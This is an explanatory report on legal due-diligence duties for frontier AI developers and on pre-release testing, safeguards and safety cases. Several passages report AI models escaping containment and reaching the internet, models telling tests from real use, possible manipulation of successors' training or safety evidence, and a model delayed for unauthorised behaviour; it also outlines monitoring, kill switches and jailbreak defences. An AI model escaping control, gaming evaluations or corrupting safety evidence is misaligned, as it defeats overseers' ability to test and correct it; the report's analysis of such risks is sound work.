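# Due diligence duties for frontier AI developers, and when they amount to a ban

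## What do due diligence, reasonable care and a de facto shutdown mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. Such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or it could act in ways its developer cannot control. Legislators in the United States and Europe have therefore begun to require developers to look into these dangers before releasing a model. Lawyers call this due diligence, which means the investigation, testing and precaution that come before a risky decision.

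The duties now in force are fairly mild, but bills before the US Congress at the end of 2026 would go much further. Critics of such proposals have argued since California debated one in 2024 that a strict enough duty to be careful is effectively a ban. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the law requires and when in a model's life cycle the requirement applies.

### Who owes the duty, and when

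Statutes usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

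These duties concern catastrophic harm, which, under SB 53, means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, omits the single-incident condition, so a series of smaller harms might count under it.

A law could attach a duty to at least five decisions a developer makes. The developer decides to train the model, use it inside the company, give it to a few chosen outsiders, offer it to the public and, in some cases, publish its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run.

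Models can cause harm during training and internal use, before any customer has them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another technology company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists this incident alongside similar ones at Anthropic and Meta. A duty that began at release would have started too late to cover any of these incidents. SB 53 places a light duty on internal use by requiring a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

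Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos in April 2026. As Lee (2026) recounts in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the company withheld Mythos from the public because the model could attack computer systems, and instead set up a $100 million cybersecurity coalition, Project Glasswing. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can narrow or withdraw access if something goes wrong. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

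### Negligence, and the case of the tugboats

Long before anyone wrote a statute about AI, the general law of negligence applied to the companies that now build it. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", a provision that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of SB 1047, the state's 2024 bill on frontier models. Someone who sues for negligence has to establish four things:

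1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less than reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances.
3. Causation: the breach led to the harm.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

An American shipping case shows how the steps fit together. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable. They had a duty to look after their tows, and they fell short of it because neither had a working radio receiver, so neither master heard the evening forecast of strengthening winds. The evidence of causation was unusually good. Four other tows had taken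 shelter after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one. The damage was the loss of the barges and their coal.

Only one coastal tug line supplied radios at the time, but Hand did not accept that as a defence. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so courts must in the end decide what care requires. A receiver cost little and worked reasonably well. Hand did not need the remark about custom to decide the case, since he also found that the trade had no settled custom about radios, but it is the part that matters for AI. If every frontier developer skipped a cheap and effective test, that shared practice would be no defence.

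In US courts, failure to follow industry safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, and compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A legislature can change that by enacting a safe harbour, a rule that protects any developer who has met a stated standard.

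In the tugboat case, the barge owners pleaded that they had used due diligence to keep their vessels seaworthy. Hand found that the inspection of the pumps, at least, had been perfunctory, and that a sufficient one would have prevented the loss. A developer that runs a safety test only as a formality would have the same difficulty claiming due diligence.

Duty is probably the easiest of the four steps to apply to AI, because a company owes care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Causation is much harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A court may also treat a criminal's misuse of a model as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability, if the developer could not have foreseen it. The damage requirement rules out some harms, since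 election interference, for example, does not easily translate into physical injury or lost property. A claim for damages also comes after the injury, so on its own it does not forbid a release, though it may change what the release ends up costing the developer.

### The Hand formula

The tugboat case left open how a court should decide which precautions are reasonable. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, offered a rule of thumb. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The owner's duty, Hand reasoned, depended on three quantities: the probability P of an accident, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions.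 Failure to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss it guards against, discounted by how likely that loss is. The quantities move with circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, while the burden includes the fact that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. Hand's actual ruling was narrow: in that harbour, in wartime traffic, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse.

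The Hand formula is well known but less often used. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and argues that he applied it in none of them. On Wright's account, courts mostly decide by asking what people in a given relationship owe one another. Hand himself conceded in the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of taking care is the only one of the three factors that can ever be quantified, and that often even this is impossible. The formula still helps identify what the parties to a dispute about reasonable care disagree on. For frontier models, the main difficulty is estimating the probability of harm (P), because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to estimate it from. When the potential loss (L) is thousands of deaths, a small change in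 P can change whether the formula requires a precaution.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Reasonable care is one of several things a law can demand. In rough order from the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Disclosure. The developer must tell the public or the government what it has found. Under SB 53 it publishes a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A duty of this kind leaves the decision to release with the company, however alarming the report.

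2. Following one's own published plan. SB 53 also makes large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document setting out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. The company chooses most of the content, so a vague plan binds it loosely and a precise promise to halt binds it tightly. State bills moved towards transparency and away from liability partly because of the fight over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

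3. Reasonable care. Here a court or regulator judges the developer's conduct by an outside standard. SB 53 speaks of "due care" proportional to the foreseeable risks, but only in its statement of purposes, and not among its commands.

4. Reasonable assurance. The developer must be justifiably confident that the model is safe, though not certain. Early versions of SB 1047 used this standard, and legislators later replaced it with reasonable care, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes. The two phrases sound alike, but a company could run every sensible test, and so take reasonable care, and still lack grounds for confidence at the end.

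5. Strict liability. The developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, though courts rarely lengthen the list. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability tends to reduce accident risks more effectively than negligence does.

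6. Prior approval. The developer may not release the model until an authority agrees. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a licensing system, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

7. Prohibition. The law forbids the activity outright. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

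The order is only approximate. Strict liability can ruin a company whose model does harm, but it leaves the company free to release the model and accept that risk, which an enforced duty of reasonable assurance does not. Having to get approval from a lenient agency might burden a developer less than either.

### How a duty of care can stop a model

A de facto shutdown occurs when a rule stops release or development without expressly prohibiting it. The Sanders bill's ban on superintelligence would not be one, because the prohibition is explicit. Less strict duties could lead to a de facto shutdown in four ways.

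A law may require proof that nobody can supply. Researchers at Caltech who opposed SB 1047 called it "virtually impossible" to show that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophe. Brookings agrees that such proof is virtually impossible, but notes that the bill at the time required reasonable assurance and expressly said this did not mean certainty. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much confidence a law requires and how much the available tests can provide.

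Compliance may cost more than a developer can afford. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, after industry leaders had called for a slowdown, that regulation, "if strongly implemented", would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The effect would depend on how much compliance costs. A fixed cost that a company with billions in revenue could absorb might well put a small one out of business, and the California Legislature cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason for focusing SB 53 on frontier developers.

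Approval may never arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. But if a model is illegal until the agency approves it, a staff shortage instead delays every model in the queue. The government can also withhold permission that no statute clearly requires. The White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that it had the legal authority to do so.

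Finally, liability may be so uncertain that no developer dares proceed. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable idea that states may apply differently, and they note that insurers might be unable to cover catastrophic AI risks. They also give reasons to doubt that this would stop everyone. A company cannot pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount don't deter it further. And the companies most eager to proceed will be those that judge their own models safest, rightly or wrongly. Uncertain liability therefore seems more likely to stop cautious developers than to stop the whole field.

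Shutdowns also differ in how much they stop. In mid-2026 the US government switched off a single model, Anthropic's Fable 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* presents that shutdown as the spur for the industry's own proposals on pre-release testing. Under the Sanders bill, a whole company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The bill's pause on advanced AI would apply to the entire field. A general duty of care can have any of these effects without a change in its wording, because how much it stops depends on how many developers cannot meet it.

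Shutdowns also differ in how long they last. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced development only until a new federal department had written safety rules, the Los Angeles Times reports. That pause would have no set end date and would last as long as the department took to write the rules. A developer waiting for evidence of safety that no one yet knows how to produce would be in much the same position, because the stop would be formally temporary but have no foreseeable end.

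## What must a developer do today before releasing a frontier model?

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are the main laws on frontier models already in force in the United States and Europe. SB 53, a less strict version of the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). New York and Illinois have enacted laws that closely follow California's, but neither takes effect until 2027. An executive order of June 2026 adds a voluntary federal scheme.

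| Law | Applies from | Who is covered | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York |
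| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A due diligence law can require a result, such as an acceptable level of risk, or a process, such as publishing a safety plan and following it. If the law requires only a process, a developer who has completed it may release the model whatever the process revealed.

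### California's published plans

SB 53 mostly sets procedural requirements. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model internally. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model.

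The act does not set the thresholds itself or specify any test result that should prevent a release. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that makes little use of outside testers could probably comply by describing that limited use.

The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks that arise in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

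Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. This builds marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, into the law. However, the comparison excludes other foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same one.

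Developers must release a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic information: the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else they did under their framework.

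Developers may publish the report at the same time as the model, so the law gives nobody outside the company time to object before release. They may also leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

These duties can begin before a public launch. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to selected companies, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, would probably count as deployment.

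In California, a bad test result can make a release unlawful only if the release would violate the company's own framework. For example, if a company promises in its framework not to release any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen until certain safeguards work, releasing such a model without those safeguards would break state law.

But the company could rewrite the promise first. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The penalty for breaking the promise is also small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The act provides for court orders to protect whistleblowers, but its penalty section doesn't provide for orders to halt a release.

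There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can guide later policy. If the aim is to gather that evidence, the size of the fines matters less than whether the disclosures are detailed and true. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

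### New York's deleted ban

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went further than this. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by crimes the model committed without meaningful human intervention. A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against the same risk before deployment.

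The prohibition on deployment applied whenever the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had written a thorough safety plan and run every test in it.

That falls well short of requiring zero risk. The word "unreasonable" would presumably have let a court weigh the danger against the benefits of release and the cost of further precautions, much as courts do in negligence cases. The main difference from negligence was that the state would not have had to wait for an injury. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to stop, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation, so the prohibition would have covered some models that never left the company.

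It never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but in a form that reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. The new article contains no ban on unreasonable risk, no separate duty to install safeguards against it and no express power to seek an injunction. The maximum penalties fell by 90%. As in SB 53, due care appears only in the legislature's opening findings.

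New York's remaining requirements are close to SB 53's, and a little stricter in places. Large developers must describe their practices "in detail", and developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may add reporting requirements. The duties apply to developers that train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

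The new article's one prohibition bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's running costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the article gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

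### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois has copied most of this in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is also the first state law to make frontier developers hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement much like New York's, and developers must publish transparency reports when they release models. The safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

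The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor once a year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but may require auditors to read it on the developer's premises or take no notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has departed from it, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and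 the Attorney General.

Such an audit examines the company's conduct, and the auditor does not have to decide under the act whether a model is safe enough to release. Audits are also annual, so a model could go on sale and become obsolete before an auditor reviewed the decision to release it. Still, the audits close a gap in the California scheme, where the company is the main source of information about whether it has kept its own promises. An auditor's finding that a developer ignored its framework would give the Attorney General much of the evidence needed for a penalty case.

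None of the three state laws contains a safe harbour. Each leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that has filed every document on time can still face an ordinary negligence claim if its model hurts someone.

### How a company decides that risk is acceptable under the EU Code

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes these duties in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

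CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must complete a full risk assessment before that date too. The assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider identifies risks. It draws up a list using past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. It must also include certain risks that the Code specifies for everyone.

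2. It writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

3. It analyses each risk. This involves background research and state-of-the-art tests of the model, some of them open-ended so that they can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It may express the answer as a number, or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

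4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, they must describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The provider has to justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

5. It adds a safety margin. The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, the model may become more capable after the assessment, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

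6. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may proceed only if the answer is yes.

Suppose a provider's top risk tier for biological weapons covers models that can guide a novice, and under its framework such a model is acceptable only if its filters withstand determined attempts to defeat them. Tests place a new model just below that tier. Because of the safety margin, the provider has to allow for the tests having understated the model's ability, so it would probably need to install the stronger filters anyway.

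If the risk is not acceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon won't be, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the provider to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The provider must also add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable. The Code puts no limit on the number of rounds, so a provider whose safeguards never become good enough can never release the model. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so an unacceptable risk could in principle halt training.

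On paper, the Code requires providers to achieve a result but lets each one choose the standard for judging it. It sets no maximum acceptable probability of a disaster or number of deaths. Two providers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence while both following their own frameworks.

Some requirements limit this freedom. Signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risk. This is a tougher benchmark than what competitors usually do, and it resembles Learned Hand's point about tugboat radios. Before release, they must also send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A weak argument in the report would succeed only if nobody at the AI Office challenged it.

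Whether anybody would depends partly on staffing. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. In a statement published with it, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose the fines in the table above, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It can therefore challenge a company's judgement that its model's risks are acceptable, and can keep the model out of Europe. None of these American state laws gives the state an equivalent power over frontier models.

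### Thirty days' early access in Washington

The federal scheme is much weaker as written. President Trump signed the executive order behind it on 2 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would seem to fall outside it.

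Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of those capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that officials had until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company may use the framework to ask whether its model is covered, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public launch could be later still.

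The length of that period was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. That difference could matter a great deal to a company in a close race, but only if the company chose to take part.

The order expressly rules out reading its provisions as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). It attaches no legal consequence to a bad test result. In practice, the government has had more influence than this wording suggests. For example, it refused to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos. Several bills in Congress would give the government formal powers, but none has become law.

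### Which rules could stop a release?

Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model's safeguards often fail, but the company still wants to release it.

In California, the developer could lawfully release the model if its framework allowed the release, or if it changed the framework first. It would have to publish an honest summary of the test results, which might cause an outcry and could be used against it in a later negligence case, but the act would not require it to wait. From January 2027, the same would be true in New York and Illinois once the developer had filed its disclosure statement. Those two states forbid a large developer to operate without a statement on file, so they could stop a release under these laws, but only over missing paperwork or an unpaid fee. The June executive order could not stop a release.

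Under the original New York bill, a court could have found this model's risk unreasonable and ordered the company not to deploy it.

Of the rules now in force, only the European ones could do something similar. A company that had signed the Code would have to hold the model back unless it could justify the risk as acceptable, which would be hard to do in good faith with failing safeguards. If it released the model anyway, or had never signed, the Commission could restrict the model's access to the European market under the AI Act, but could not prevent its release in the United States.

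## What would careful pre-release work consist of, and what does it cost?

The laws now in force mostly leave developers to decide how to test a model and which results should stop them, so most of what outsiders know about careful pre-release work comes from the companies' own policies and from researchers who have compared them. This section goes through the steps in order for a hypothetical company that has just trained a model with strong biology capabilities. The company plans to have its own staff use the model first, then sell access to the public.

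### Finding the dangers and measuring them

The company first works out how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. "Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test, so the company must identify who might misuse the model and what currently stops them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates two cases. In the first, people with roughly an undergraduate science degree get significant help in making and using a known kind of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Testing the model's knowledge of pathogens might reveal something about the first danger but very little about the second.

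Other threats need the same treatment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that the threats they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Next the company measures what the model can do. It can ask the model expert questions, have it attempt parts of the work, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. According to METR, Anthropic used all three on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model.

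The company also has to choose a baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model only with the best one already on sale, and reach a very dangerous model through a series of releases that each seemed only slightly more dangerous than the last.

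A test shows only what the model did on that occasion, and the model may be capable of more. Drawing out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and time. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush the elicitation. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared address full elicitation.

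The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. More skilful testers can't entirely solve this newer problem. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting a level at which training or evaluation must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

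When the results are unclear, a careful developer assumes the worse answer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The company in the example would do the same if its uplift trial were too small to settle the question.

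### Adding safeguards and protecting the weights

Developers usually layer their safeguards against misuse, because each one sometimes fails. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers. It would control who could use a model and on what terms. Classifiers, separate models that recognise dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring would look for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

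The company then attacks its own safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, and in 2026 it tried to build an automated system to match the combined efforts of hundreds of these participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared the system with bounty programmes it ran against its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic set and judged this test itself, but comparing the system with human attackers is still more informative than counting blocked prompts.

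All of this work protects only the copy of the model on the company's servers. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic's planned precautions included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't promise to do so alone.

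An open-weight developer gives up these protections at release. It would have to show that the model is safe even after someone removes its safeguards, which in practice probably means showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

### Before the company's own staff use the model

The company in the example could do everything described so far and still be careless if it checked the model only before the public launch, because employees often give a model more access than customers can. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure.

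Anthropic worries that models used heavily inside an AI company might manipulate how the company trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. A check just before public release might then rely on corrupted evidence. Regulators may also be unaware of the problem, since internal use can remain invisible to them, as Kierans and colleagues point out.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment.

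These controls have failed at least once since the Hugging Face incident. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model exploited a configuration error in OpenAI's network and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The model was still in training, so even a review before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent this failure.

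### Making the case for release

Once the company has test results and a list of safeguards, it has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and explain why that risk is acceptable. Developers increasingly do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. They borrowed the method from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

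*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a safety case for an AI model typically relies on one or more of three arguments. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were able, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

If tests show that the biology model could help a novice, the company can no longer argue that the model lacks that ability and has to rely on its safeguards. Its main claim might be that release won't make novices significantly more likely to kill large numbers of people. To support this, it would need to show that its filters stop dangerous answers, that it can detect and shut out people who get past them, and that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights. Setting out the argument this way helps a critic find the weak point. For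 example, if the red team attacked the filters only in English, the company has little evidence about attacks in other languages.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much longer argument of this kind. The part on misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. In the third, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular way it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

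Anthropic thinks two of these reasons make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

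According to The Indian Express, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. But it has begun to prepare them before some training runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

### Review, decision and withdrawal

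People who have spent months building a model are poorly placed to find faults in the safety case for releasing it, so a careful company gives that case to outsiders, with enough access to check it. For highly capable models, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports. Since April 2026, a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one.

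Someone then has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with a board committee overseeing them. A company's own process can stop a product. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" on balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from this remark how far the model fell short.

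If the company releases the model, it keeps watching for new jailbreaks and for abilities that its tests missed. It also needs a quick way to restrict or withdraw the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control for research work that can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

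### If-then commitments

A company that chooses its standards just before a launch will feel pressure to choose convenient ones. Safety frameworks deal with this through if-then commitments, under which a company whose model reaches a stated level of danger must take stated precautions before going further.

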